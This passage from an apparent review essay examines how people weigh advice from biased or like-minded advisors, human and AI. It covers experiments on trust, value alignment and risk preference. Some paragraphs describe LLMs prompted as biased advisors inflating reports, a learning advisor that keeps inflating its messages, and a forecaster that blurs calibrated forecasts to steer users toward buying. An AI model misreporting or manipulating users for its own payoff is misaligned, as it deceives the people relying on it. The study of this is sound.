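Some of these assumptions fit machines well, since users often cannot check what a machine tells them and a company can build a system to serve its own goals. It is less clear that machines are vague for strategic reasons. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight large language models the role of the biased advisor and told them the true value, their bias and the payoffs. The models typically reported the true value plus their bias, rather than a range. At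 a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

A user can easily correct a constant exaggeration once she knows its size. Even if she takes the figure at face value, a bias of 0.05 gives her a squared error of only 0.0025, far less than the 0.016 she can expect from a strategic advisor. So the theory may underestimate how useful advice from current language models is. But the models had no incentive to be vague in this experiment, because the simulated user had already learned to correct for their exaggeration. Some of the models could also give vague advice. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the best one stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages.

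A machine that learns from its users' reactions may behave differently. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study an advisor that adjusts its messages by trial and error to increase its own payoff, much as a rental platform might learn which price suggestions its hosts will follow. When the advisor's preferences conflict with the user's, the learning never settles into one of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations, the advisor kept trying to inflate its reports, so the meaning of its messages kept changing. The messages still conveyed more information than the best equilibrium allows and left both sides better off. This result depends on the user always knowing what the messages currently mean. A user who learned last month to subtract 5 points could now be subtracting too much or too little.

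Crawford and Sobel also assume that the advisor cannot commit to a reporting policy. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the main alternative, Bayesian persuasion, in which the advisor commits to a policy before it learns the facts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues think cheap talk suits language models better, because a model replies after seeing the relevant information and nobody has verified its policy. A simple credit-scoring formula that a regulator has inspected is closer to an advisor that has committed to a policy.

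The client in the model has only one advisor, but a person can often consult several machines. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that competition between AI advisors with different biases can serve a user almost as well as an advisor that shares her goals would. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisors' goals is close to hers. A cautious user would gain little from consulting five tools that all recommend more risk than she wants.

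The model's least realistic assumption may be that the client knows the advisor's bias. People have to guess a machine's aims, and some models of delegation include the possibility that they guess wrong. Even when people know the bias, they don't respond as the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted them too heavily.

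### Forecasts and recommendations

If a machine and its user have different values, the user is better off with a forecast than with a recommendation, because she can apply her own threshold to it. Take again the advisor that acts above 20% and the person who acts above 50%, and suppose that the chance of danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If each error costs her 1, the average cost per case depends on what the machine tells her:

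| What she receives | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.50 |
| A recommendation, which she always follows | 0.34 |
| A forecast, to which she applies her own threshold | 0.25 |

The value mismatch takes away more than a third of what the machine's knowledge could have saved her. She should still follow the recommendation if she knows nothing else about the case, since a recommendation to act means the chance of danger averages 60%. But if her average loss from using her own judgment is only 0.30 per case, she does better relying on that judgment alone than always following the machine, even though the machine forecasts more accurately.

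Whether it is reasonable to reject the advice also depends on how common danger is. If the chance of danger never exceeded 60%, it would average 40% in the cases where the machine recommended acting. A person with a threshold of 50% and no other evidence should then reject every such recommendation.

Calibrated forecasts are useful to people with very different values. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster that does not know what its users care about. It shows that people who act on calibrated forecasts do at least about as well in the long run as they would if they knew only how often the event happens overall, whatever they stand to gain or lose. Training a forecaster to do well on one measure of accuracy does not guarantee this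 for every user. Elkan similarly advises people who build such systems to estimate probabilities first and then account for how bad each kind of error is.

Calibration is a weak guarantee, because a forecaster can be calibrated while giving only the overall frequency, which is often not much help. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows how a self-interested forecaster can exploit this. In the paper's example, the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others, equally often in the long run. A forecaster who mixes some days of each kind together can announce 60% and 40% instead, and still pass a calibration test because it rains on 60% of the "60%" days and 40% of the "40%" days. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance exceeds 30% would leave it at home on half of all days with honest forecasts, but would carry it every day with the vaguer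 ones. A forecaster who sells umbrellas would therefore prefer to give the vaguer forecasts. Calibration limits how far a forecaster can mislead people, but does not ensure that it tells them everything it knows.

Recommendations can have a further drawback if people feel pressure to follow them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision maker who treats the recommendation as a default and is averse to departing from it. For example, a doctor may fear the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure even if she believes it is wrong for her patient. In their model, such people follow recommendations too often, and an algorithm can improve decisions by sometimes withholding its recommendation. A forecast may create less pressure, though a judge might be just as reluctant to release a defendant whom a machine had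 labelled high-risk.

A forecast also requires more of the user, who has to work out her own threshold. That is fairly easy when deciding whether to carry an umbrella but much harder when choosing a pension, because she would need forecasts for many products and a clear idea of how much risk she can bear.

### Telling doubt from disagreement

When a person declines to act on a machine's warning, her refusal shows only that she thinks the chance of danger is below the level at which she would act. She may doubt the machine's accuracy, or her values may lead her to set that level higher than the machine does. A single refusal fits both explanations equally well, which economists call an identification problem.

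Seeing more refusals of the same kind may not show whether a person doubts the machine's accuracy or has a different threshold for acting. Suppose two people see the machine's forecasts in hundreds of cases, and danger is present in 10% of them. One shares the machine's threshold of 20% but doubts its accuracy, so she averages each forecast with the 10% base rate. She treats a forecast of 30% as 20%, and therefore acts only on forecasts above 30%. The other believes every forecast but has a threshold of 30%, so the two make the same decision in every case.

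Theoretical work on inferring beliefs from choices has reached similar conclusions. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, without assumptions about what information people have, any pattern of choices is consistent with perfectly rational learning. It adds that researchers can never observe preferences directly in data from outside the laboratory. Researchers who infer officials' thresholds from the cases in which they overrule a machine face the same problem.

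An experimenter can tell the doubter from the believer by changing the stakes. When payments make a miss four times as costly as a false alarm, both act on forecasts above 30%. If the experimenter makes the two errors equally costly, the doubter acts only when she thinks the probability is above 50%, which takes a forecast above 90%. The believer's original threshold of 30% implied that she gave false alarms about 1.7 times as much weight, relative to misses, as the payments did. If she still does, her threshold rises to 63%, so she acts on a forecast of 75% while the doubter waits. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) proves a general result of this kind. Researchers can recover people's private information and detect biased beliefs if they observe enough different decision problems and that information does not depend on which problem people face.

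The doubter and the believer also respond differently to a change in the machine's accuracy. If both learn that its forecasts are perfectly reliable, the doubter starts to act on forecasts above 20%, while the believer acts as before.

A researcher cannot tell why people rejected the machine's advice by changing only its threshold. If the machine recommended action above 30% instead of 20%, both people would accept all its recommendations, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that both had wanted a machine that shared their values. To avoid this, the researcher needs to measure each person's threshold separately, for example with choices like Holt and Laury's, in which participants know the odds and receive no advice.

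Asking people for their own probabilities is another way to tell the two apart, and *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) gives a further reason to ask. It examines how to find out which of two parties is better informed when nobody can see what would have happened under a different decision. If the parties decide one after the other, their decisions alone can never show who is better informed, but forecasts of the outcomes of the actions they take can help.

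Suspicion about a machine's purpose can also lower the probability people assign to its forecasts. To test for this, a study has to tell participants different things about who the machine serves, while giving everyone the same forecasts and the same record of accuracy. If people who are told that the machine works for a seller assign lower probabilities than the others do, the difference comes from distrust of its motives.

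## Do people give more weight to advisors who share their values?

In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) varied the accuracy and shared values of human advisors separately, so that they could tell whether each affects how people use advice. They were testing a psychological model of why people follow or ignore advice about risk.

### The trust-confidence-cooperation model

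Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a trust and confidence model*, give two reasons why people cooperate with an advisor. People trust an advisor's competence, which the paper calls confidence, based on the advisor's past performance. They trust an advisor's motives, which the paper calls social trust, when they judge that the advisor's values resemble their own. Either kind of trust can lead people to say they trust the advisor, use the advice in their own estimates or act on it.

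In the model, trust in an advisor's motives can also affect trust in the advisor's competence. Someone who trusts an advisor's motives may judge the advisor's mistakes less harshly, so the advisor can keep a reputation for competence despite a poor record. This link is based on research on first impressions, which finds that evidence about a person's morality tends to outweigh evidence about performance.

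Early tests of the model were surveys. Siegrist and colleagues interviewed 1,313 Swiss residents by telephone about the risks of electromagnetic fields. According to Twyman and colleagues, trust in competence in this survey was only weakly linked to past performance but was directly affected by trust in motives. Siegrist and colleagues suggested that people who knew little about electromagnetic fields could not judge the authorities' record, and so relied on their trust in the authorities' motives. A later survey comparing a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one partly supported this idea.

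In other surveys, people who trusted a nuclear waste agency more also thought its values were closer to their own (correlations of 0.66 and 0.68). But people who already distrust an agency may conclude that it has the wrong values, and the surveys cannot show which opinion came first.

### An experiment with human advisors

Twyman and colleagues asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from 32 activities, including scuba diving, mining, cycling and taking heroin. For each activity, students saw estimates from two advisors, one from a government agency and one from a consumer organization, and then gave their own. One advisor's estimates were typically off by 5% and the other's by 20%. For the first 16 activities, students learned the true risk after each answer, so they could work out which advisor was more accurate. They received no feedback on the last 16, which the researchers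 used to measure trust.

Before the task, students agreed or disagreed with five statements: that politics are important, that people should do more for the environment, that money matters more than most things, that people should be more moral, and that being sociable is a good thing. Students then saw a photograph of each advisor beside a short text about that advisor's values. One advisor had given the same five answers as the student, and the other had given the opposite answers. The like-minded advisor was the accurate one for half the students and the inaccurate one for the rest.

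Students saw the advice before giving any estimate, so the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice. Instead, they measured how close each answer was to one advisor's estimate compared with the other's, on a scale where 0.5 means both advisors had equal influence and 1 means the student copied the accurate one. The average was about 0.6. Students also rated their trust in each type of advisor, and these ratings favoured the accurate advisor slightly less than their answers did.

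Across the two measures, students also trusted the accurate advisor about half a standard deviation more when that advisor shared their values than when the inaccurate one did.

The students had learned surprisingly little from the advisors' records. If one advisor has a typical error of 5% and the other 20%, the best weight on the accurate advisor is 94%. Someone who gave that advisor a weight of 60% would have a typical error of 8.5%, compared with 5% for copying the accurate advisor. Shared values might have less influence on people who pay more attention to accuracy.

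Twyman and colleagues found no interaction between accuracy and shared values, and concluded that the two affect trust independently. However, their design could hardly have detected an interaction, because every student saw one like-minded advisor and one with opposing values. Suppose shared values add 2 points to a student's trust in any advisor, and the accurate advisor leads by 5 points when like-minded and by 1 point when the inaccurate one is. Those leads could be exactly the same if she forgave a like-minded advisor's mistakes more readily, so that shared values added 3 points for an inaccurate advisor and only 1 for an accurate one. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to show some students two like-minded advisors, or two with opposing values.

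The five statements also had little to do with the task. A person's opinion about being sociable does not affect how many people die while canoeing, and both advisors were supposed to be estimating the same facts. People who share a value may still want different outcomes. If a customer and a salesman both believe that money matters more than most things, the customer has a reason to be careful.

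Students may simply have preferred advisors who resembled them. They also trusted advisors of their own sex and age group more, an effect only slightly smaller than that of shared values. Twyman and colleagues had expected this, because people of the same sex and a similar age tend to have similar attitudes to risk and technology. But every student was told directly about the advisors' values, so the experiment cannot show whether students used sex and age as clues to those values.

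Another possibility is that people think like-minded advisors are more competent. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found in *Epistemic spillovers* that participants believed people who shared their politics were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* found that whether an expert agreed with participants about abortion affected their opinion of the expert more than twice as much as whether the expert had a relevant academic background. If shared values raise trust mainly by making an advisor seem more accurate, the mismatch and accuracy explanations partly describe the same process.

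### Machines that seem like-minded

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reviews early evidence that users prefer computers with a personality like their own. In one study it describes, dominant people gave higher ratings to a dominant restaurant-ranking system and submissive people to a submissive one, but the match did not make the system more persuasive.

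Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary how closely an AI advisor's values matched a person's own. They had 89 people imagine rescuing a hostage from a building with the help of five AI agents. Each participant first completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, achievement and benevolence. One agent then gave advice that expressed the participant's two most important values, another expressed the next two, and so on. All five reported the same facts about the building so that they would seem equally competent.

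The researchers had expected participants to see the first agent as the most similar to themselves, but participants rated the second one higher. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that a general questionnaire misses which values matter in a given situation. Self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) often came first in participants' answers, but security is more relevant to someone about to enter a dangerous building. Participants may also have read some of the advice as expressing values the researchers didn't intend. A narrower preference, such as how much risk a person will accept, is easier to match to a task.

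The agents' intended values did not produce the expected ratings, so the researchers compared trust with perceived similarity instead. The two had a rank correlation of 0.46, and similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest on both.

This evidence is weaker than it would have been if the intended values had worked as planned. Participants rated each agent's values and trustworthiness immediately after reading its advice, so people who liked the advice for any reason could have rated both highly. The agents also recommended different things. One said the kidnapper should be handed over to the police, and a participant who thought this was sensible might have trusted the agent without considering its values.

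### Agreement and shared values

An advisor agrees with a person if it recommends what she would have chosen anyway, and it can do so even if their values differ. A cautious investor may turn down a fund because it is too risky, and a reckless one may turn it down because it is too dull. Two equally cautious investors can also disagree about a fund because only one expects a recession. Researchers often use agreement to show participants that a machine shares their values, and then cannot tell whether the agreement or the shared values caused the result.

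In *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021) used dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save several. Participants said what they would want done, then read that a self-driving car or a human driver had made the same choice or the opposite one. In the first of three experiments, with 128 people, those who wanted the driver to make the utilitarian choice of saving the greater number trusted a self-driving car much more when it did so than when it did not.

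The other two experiments, with 71 and 196 people, tested the deontological belief that it is wrong to harm someone deliberately. Yokoi and Nakayachi found no statistical evidence that people trusted a car more when it shared this belief. They concluded that the effect depends on which values a person and a car share. But the experiments may have been too small to detect a weaker effect, since a later online experiment with 609 people found that sharing either belief increased trust.

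In all these dilemmas, a car that shared the participant's belief also did what the participant wanted. The participant might have trusted the car because of its values, or because it made the decision she thought was right. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers could even see that decision as evidence of the car's competence.

People do not always take agreement as a sign of shared values. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with 2,604 participants. Even participants who agreed with an AI advisor's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human advisor. Apparently they already held other beliefs about AI, including that it would make utilitarian decisions, and kept them after agreeing with it once.

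People can also respond differently to the same recommendation depending on its source. Preliminary results in *Following AI or Humans?* suggest that people are more likely to override rule-based ethical advice from an AI than from a human. There was no significant difference for empathy-based advice. The researchers explain the results by how similar people feel to the advisor.

*Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) separated the effect of shared values from the effect of agreeing with the advice more successfully, because participants learned about the advisors' values without seeing any advice. In the first experiment, 145 people read opinions on social issues from two advisors, one conservative and one more open to change. Some participants were told that both advisors were AIs, and the others that both were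 human. They then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated how willing they would be to ask each advisor for help, and said whose advice they would rather follow.

People preferred to ask the advisor whose opinions were closer to their own, and to follow that advisor's advice. The preference for asking was about 0.8 standard deviations above zero for both AI and human advisors, and the preference for following was similar in size. Neither differed significantly between the two kinds of advisor.

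The second experiment, with 116 people, used charts that compared a participant's scores on Schwartz's ten values with those of two advisors. It also distinguished factual judgments from value judgments. Participants again preferred the like-minded advisor, whether the advisors were AIs or humans. In value judgments, this preference was weaker for AIs than for humans, but in factual judgments it did not differ significantly between them.

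Li and Xu propose that when people are asked to make a value judgment, they think about the advisor's nature and remember that an AI has no genuine values. There was clear evidence that the type of question changed the gap between AI and human advisors in whether people followed their advice (p = 0.006), but the evidence was borderline for whether people asked for it (p = 0.053).

The results fit the mismatch explanation only partly. If people prefer like-minded advisors because they pursue the right goals, the preference should be stronger in value judgments than in factual ones. Li and Xu found no significant difference in the preference between the two kinds of judgment when AI and human advisors were analyzed together. Participants preferred an advisor with similar values even on factual questions, much as the students did when estimating the risks of scuba diving.

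The study's design may also have inflated the effect. Participants knew little about the advisors apart from their values. The scenarios were imaginary, and nobody received any advice. A small preference for one advisor could decide every choice between the two, yet hardly influence someone who knew that the other had a better record.

### Overall influence and individual disagreements

When people receive actual recommendations, value similarity can increase a machine's influence by one measure and reduce it by another. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide how to allocate kidneys. They randomly assigned participants to receive recommendations from an AI with similar ethical values, from an AI with different ones, or not at all.

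When participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their decision if its values were similar to theirs. But the AI with different values had more effect on decisions overall. This is possible because an AI with different values disagrees with people more often, and so has more chances to change their minds.

The second result looks like evidence that people give more weight to a like-minded machine. It could also arise if they treat both machines in exactly the same way. Suppose a participant reviews 100 cases and finds some of them close and others clear. When an AI disagrees with her, she changes her mind in half of the close cases and a tenth of the clear ones, whichever AI it is. The AI with similar values disagrees with her in only 10 cases, all of them close. The AI with different values disagrees in the same 10 cases and in 30 clear ones:

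| | AI with similar values | AI with different values |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in close cases | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreements in clear cases | 0 | 30 |
| Decisions she changes | 5 | 8 |
| Share of disagreements in which she changes her mind | 50% | 20% |

The participant in this example never considers the AI's values, but her decisions show the same pattern as the experiment. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the effect to the similar ethical values that the AI displayed through its recommendations, and found that it did not come from people perceiving the AI as similar to themselves. This leaves open whether participants responded to those values or found it easier to defer to the AI when a decision was close.

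Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found the same pattern in tasks with right answers. They first had 305 people judge whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet the other person again. They used these answers to build machines that were equally accurate and differed only in which questions they got wrong. Some made mistakes on questions that most people got wrong, some on questions that most people found easy, and some at random.

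Another 596 people then answered 50 questions each in a judge-advisor experiment with these machines. For the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the machine had been right, and for the last 25 they could earn or lose money.

Participants accepted 43% of the opposing advice from the machine that made humanlike mistakes. They initially disagreed with it in 25.6% of cases and switched to its answer in 11.1% of all cases. They accepted only 26% of the opposing advice from the machine that made unusual mistakes, disagreeing at first in 56.8% of cases and switching in 15.0%. The second machine still changed more answers overall, and it left people slightly more accurate because it was more often right where they were wrong.

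Participants rated the machine with humanlike mistakes as about 6 percentage points more accurate than the one with unusual mistakes. They also found it more useful and more predictable. Because the machines were equally accurate and did not express values, neither a difference in skill nor a value mismatch can explain these ratings.

A machine's agreement with you can be good evidence that it is accurate. Suppose a person who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly thinks a machine is equally likely to be as accurate as she is or to be guessing, and that their errors are independent. An accurate machine would agree with her 68% of the time, and a guessing one 50% of the time. If the machine agrees with her five times in a row, she should raise the probability that it is accurate from 50% to 82%. The participants had less reason to judge its accuracy this way, because they had already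 seen how accurate the machine was on 25 questions. They may have remembered its unusual mistakes better, because mistakes that hardly any person would make can seem absurd.

Some of the difference between 43% and 26% probably comes from the questions rather than from participants' opinions of the machines. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Their estimates imply that participants accepted about 47% of correct opposing advice from the machine with humanlike mistakes and 36% from the one with unusual mistakes. For incorrect advice, the figures were about 34% and 12%. The machine with unusual mistakes was wrong only on easy questions, where participants could readily spot its errors. This could explain much of the larger gap for incorrect advice, even if participants didn't distrust the machine in general.

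If people often accept a like-minded machine's advice when it differs from their first answer, that alone doesn't show that they trust like-minded machines more. To test this, a researcher would have to compare disagreements in which participants were equally confident in their first answer, or show everyone the same recommendations and vary only what participants believe about the machine.

### Shared reasons and shared decisions

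An advisor can recommend the decision a person favors but give reasons she rejects, or recommend the opposite and appeal to values she holds. In the experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied both agreement on what to do, which they call decision alignment, and agreement on the values behind it, which they call reason alignment.

The researchers gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and then eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set one value against another. In one of them, a person has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare a work presentation. The first option fits benevolence, which covers care for the people close to you, and the second fits achievement. For a participant who scored higher on benevolence, the three AI advisors gave this advice:

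| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned on both | Go to the party | Being there shows care for your friend |
| Aligned on the decision only | Go to the party | Going shows competence and strengthens your reputation |
| Aligned on the reason only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

After reading all three replies, participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one aligned only on the reason in 40% of cases, the one aligned on both the reason and the decision in 31%, and the one aligned only on the decision in 29%. The reason-only advisor's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant.

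Park and colleagues suggest that people who ask for advice may want to hear an alternative, especially if it appeals to values they already hold. If this is right, people would find an AI that always confirms their decisions less attractive as an advisor than one that shares their values and sometimes disagrees.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the researchers misjudged which decision some participants favoured. They inferred this from the questionnaire, but general values are an imperfect guide to particular choices. A benevolent person may still want to stay home before an important presentation. Suppose the questionnaire correctly predicted what participants wanted only 60% of the time, and participants always picked an advisor who recommended what they wanted. In the other 40% of cases, they would choose the advisor aligned only on the reason, because no other advisor recommended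 the other option. They would divide the remaining 60% between the other two advisors. The actual results were almost exactly the same.

A fourth advisor, who recommended the other option and appealed to the other value, would have helped test this. Participants who wanted that option would then have had two advisors to choose from, as the others did. Asking participants what they would do before showing them any advice would have been a more direct test.

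The fairest way to test whether shared reasons affect people's choice of advisor is to compare the two advisors who made the same recommendation. Participants chose the one who appealed to their own values only 1.9 percentage points more often than the one who appealed to the opposing value, and this difference was not significant (p = 0.54). The experiment therefore offers little evidence that people prefer an advisor for its reasons alone.

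### Asking for advice and handing over a decision

Park and colleagues then asked participants about six new tasks, including replying to an apology, screening job candidates and dividing a charity donation. For each task, participants said which of the same advisors, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and could write back themselves or let an advisor draft a reply for them to review.

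Participants refused every advisor in 12% of cases when deciding whom to consult, 27% when considering a draft, and 38% when deciding whether to let an advisor act for them. The first and last figures are the easiest to compare because they come from the same six tasks. Many people would listen to an AI's opinion on an apology or a job candidate but would not let it make the decision.

When participants did choose an advisor, they no longer favoured the one aligned only on the reason. Compared with their earlier choices, the balance between that advisor and the one aligned on both shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the latter, although no advisor had a clear lead in the new tasks. It makes sense to want a different opinion from an advisor you can ignore but a familiar one from an advisor who will act for you. However, participants had to guess from the advisors' earlier replies how they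 would handle the new tasks, which might also have changed their preferences.

All these choices were hypothetical, so they measure willingness to use an advisor rather than actual reliance on its advice. The refusals may also have different causes. A person may refuse to let an AI answer an apology because she doubts its judgment, because she will be responsible for the result, or because she thinks an apology deserves a personal reply. The last reason would apply even if the AI shared her values exactly and never made a mistake.

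Refusals were more common among participants with stronger values, meaning those whose scores on the two competing values in each dilemma were further apart. The third of participants with the weakest values refused to consult any advisor in 5% of cases and refused a draft in 16%, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the strongest values. Someone who cares much more about one value than another has more to lose from an advisor that weighs them differently, so this pattern fits the mismatch explanation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people with firm convictions see less need for advice. When participants considered letting an advisor act for them, refusals were common in all three groups and were not significantly related to the strength of their values.

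## Do people prefer machines that take risks as they would?

If people reject a machine's advice because it accepts risks they would refuse, they should be more willing to use a machine whose risk preference matches their own. Researchers can test this by measuring how much risk a person accepts and setting a machine to accept the same amount, but few have done both. Most studies that come close to this test find that a match makes little difference, and in some, people want the machine to choose differently than they do.

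### Exploring and exploiting

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested a related preference, the tendency to try unfamiliar options. They used a ten-armed bandit task, in which participants made 70 choices, each time opening one of ten boxes. Each opening earned points that varied randomly around that box's average. The averages were centred on 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and participants had to find out which were highest. Each time, they could exploit what they knew by opening the best box so far, or explore by opening one they knew less about.

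The analysis covers 587 people, who did this task three times alone and then three more times. In the second half, 442 of them also saw an algorithm's recommendation before each choice. The algorithm estimates each box's average and how uncertain that estimate is, then recommends the box with the highest score:

score = estimated average + φ × uncertainty

The higher φ is, the more the algorithm favours boxes that the participant has rarely opened. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an exploitative version (φ = 0.4), a balanced one (1.4) or an explorative one (3.3). The three can disagree even when they have the same information:

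| Box | Estimated average | Uncertainty | Exploitative score | Balanced score | Explorative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, opened 24 times | 58 | 2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| B, opened 3 times | 50 | 5 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 66.5 |
| C, never opened | 50 | 10 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 83.0 |

The exploitative algorithm recommends box A, and the other two recommend C. If C then yields few points, the balanced algorithm goes back to A, while the explorative one recommends B, which has yielded fewer points than A so far. In simulations, the exploitative and explorative algorithms both earned about 61 points per choice and the balanced one 62, so their advice was about equally good.

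To compare people with the algorithm, the researchers estimated how reliably each participant had opened the most promising box in the first half. In their model, the chance of opening a box is proportional to e^(β × score). When two boxes' scores differ by 5 points, a person with a β of 0.1 opens the higher-scoring box 62% of the time and a person with a β of 1 opens it 99% of the time, so a lower β means more exploration. The researchers then fitted the same model to the algorithm's recommendations and used the gap between the two values of β to measure how similar the person and the algorithm were.

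Participants opened the recommended box 57 times out of 70 with the exploitative algorithm, 54 times with the balanced one and 35 times with the explorative one. These numbers overstate the algorithms' influence, because someone who already favours box A will often agree with an algorithm that keeps recommending it. So the researchers also estimated how many extra points a recommendation was worth to each participant, given what that person would probably have chosen alone.

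On this measure, similarity did not make people more willing to follow the algorithm's advice. People who explored more than their algorithm were the most willing, those who explored about as much were much less willing, and those who explored less were the least willing.

How often the algorithm changed its recommendation mattered more than how much its exploration differed from the participant's. Among people who explored less than the algorithm, those who differed from it most followed it least, but this relationship shrank by about four-fifths once the researchers accounted for the changes in recommendation. Bao and colleagues suggest that people take steady advice as a sign of expertise. Consistent with this, participants rated the explorative algorithm 0.45 out of 1 for helpfulness and the other two about 0.66.

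The published version of the study (2025) reports that people were reluctant to follow the explorative algorithm whether or not they had ignored its previous recommendation. This suggests that their reluctance wasn't just the product of a feedback loop. The algorithm works from the participant's own choices, so a person who ignores its advice to explore gets even more of that advice, which could have made the algorithm look worse than it was.

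### How exploration differs from risk-taking

Exploring is risky in the sense that an untried box could yield 25 points or 75. Bao and colleagues note that exploitative advice is less risky because its results vary less, and a cautious person might follow it for that reason.

But even someone who cares only about average payoffs has reason to explore, because what she learns can improve her later choices. Suppose she has found a box that gives 55 points on average and is considering one she has never opened. An unknown box gives 50 on average, so she expects to lose about 5 points by opening it. If the result is good enough, she can switch to the new box, and being able to switch is worth about 1 point for every choice she has left. She should therefore open it if she has 60 choices left but not if she has three, although her attitude to risk is the same in both cases.

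Participants also had little reason to fear variable results, because their bonus depended on their average over more than 400 choices and one unlucky box hardly affected it. People also respond to uncertainty differently in different situations. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites evidence that people seek uncertainty when they learn about rewards by trial and error, and many examples of people avoiding it. A person's behaviour with ten boxes may therefore reveal little about how much risk she would accept in her pension.

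Another weakness of the similarity measure is that some of what the model counts as a tendency to explore may have been inattention or error. Participants differed mainly in how random their choices were, and they generally avoided the deliberate exploration that the algorithm recommended. A person who chooses erratically has no reason to want erratic advice. She could follow a steadier algorithm and still prefer one that shared her considered attitude to risk. The participants who explored most also gained most from the algorithm's help in the second half, which suggests that many of them had been exploring too much.

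So the experiment is good evidence that people do not want a machine to copy their habits. It is weaker evidence about risk preference.

### Judging advisors by how often they win

People may judge an advisor by how often its advice turns out better than the alternative, even if the advice does worse on average. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 participants. In the first, people who had experience with a task wrote advice for others and tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when its average payoff was lower. In the other four, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries with unknown odds, with access to this human advice and an algorithm's. Some algorithms maximized the average payoff, and others picked the option that was better most of the time.

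Participants learned to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, favoured the option that usually won. This often reversed their initial preference. The pattern depended on how easily they could tell which advisor was right more often.

Suppose one option always pays $5, while another pays $6 nine times in ten and loses $10 the rest of the time. The second option pays only $4.40 on average, so an algorithm that maximizes the average recommends the safe $5. A person who sees both results after each round will see the recommended option pay less nine times in ten. She has a 35% chance of never seeing the $10 loss in the first ten rounds.

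She will look reckless if she abandons this algorithm. If the second option is instead a 10% chance of $60, which pays $6 on average, the algorithm recommends the gamble. The gamble fails nine times in ten, and she will look cautious if she abandons the algorithm. A researcher could record a mismatch in risk preference in both cases, in opposite directions, even though she only counted wins.

Counting wins may be a mistake that arises because participants had to learn the odds from experience, and a short run of results often contains no rare events. Counting wins may also be a preference, if people enjoy being right or dislike having to explain a loss. Telling participants the exact odds would help to separate the two explanations, because only a preference should persist.

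Counting wins could also explain the results of the bandit task. In the example with the 55-point box, a person who follows the advice to open an unknown box will score below 55 about 64% of the time. People who judge explorative advice one choice at a time will find it wrong more often than right, even though it leads to higher scores later. Participants may have followed the exploitative algorithm because it won more often, whatever they thought of its consistency.

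In a related argument about forecasts, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that people have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error", meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Someone who feels this way will accept a larger average error in return for a better chance of a near-perfect answer. Dietvorst and Bharti use this to explain why people reject algorithms in uncertain fields, where even the best algorithm rarely gives a near-perfect answer.

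Imagine an algorithm whose forecasts are always off by 6 units and a human whose forecasts are off by 1 unit half the time and by 13 units the other half. Which of them is more accurate depends on the measure:

| Measure | Algorithm | Human | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts within 1 unit | 0% | 50% | Human |
| Average error | 6 | 7 | Algorithm |
| Average squared error | 36 | 85 | Algorithm |

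If this person's annoyance grows with the square root of the error, it averages 2.45 for the algorithm's forecasts and 2.30 for the human's, so this person chooses the human. People take chances when the square root applies to errors, whereas the person choosing between $40 and a gamble was cautious because it applied to her gains.

Either ranking can be right, depending on the task. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a jar should choose the human if only an exact answer wins. A hospital manager forecasting how much blood to order should probably choose the algorithm, because a large shortage is much worse than a small one.

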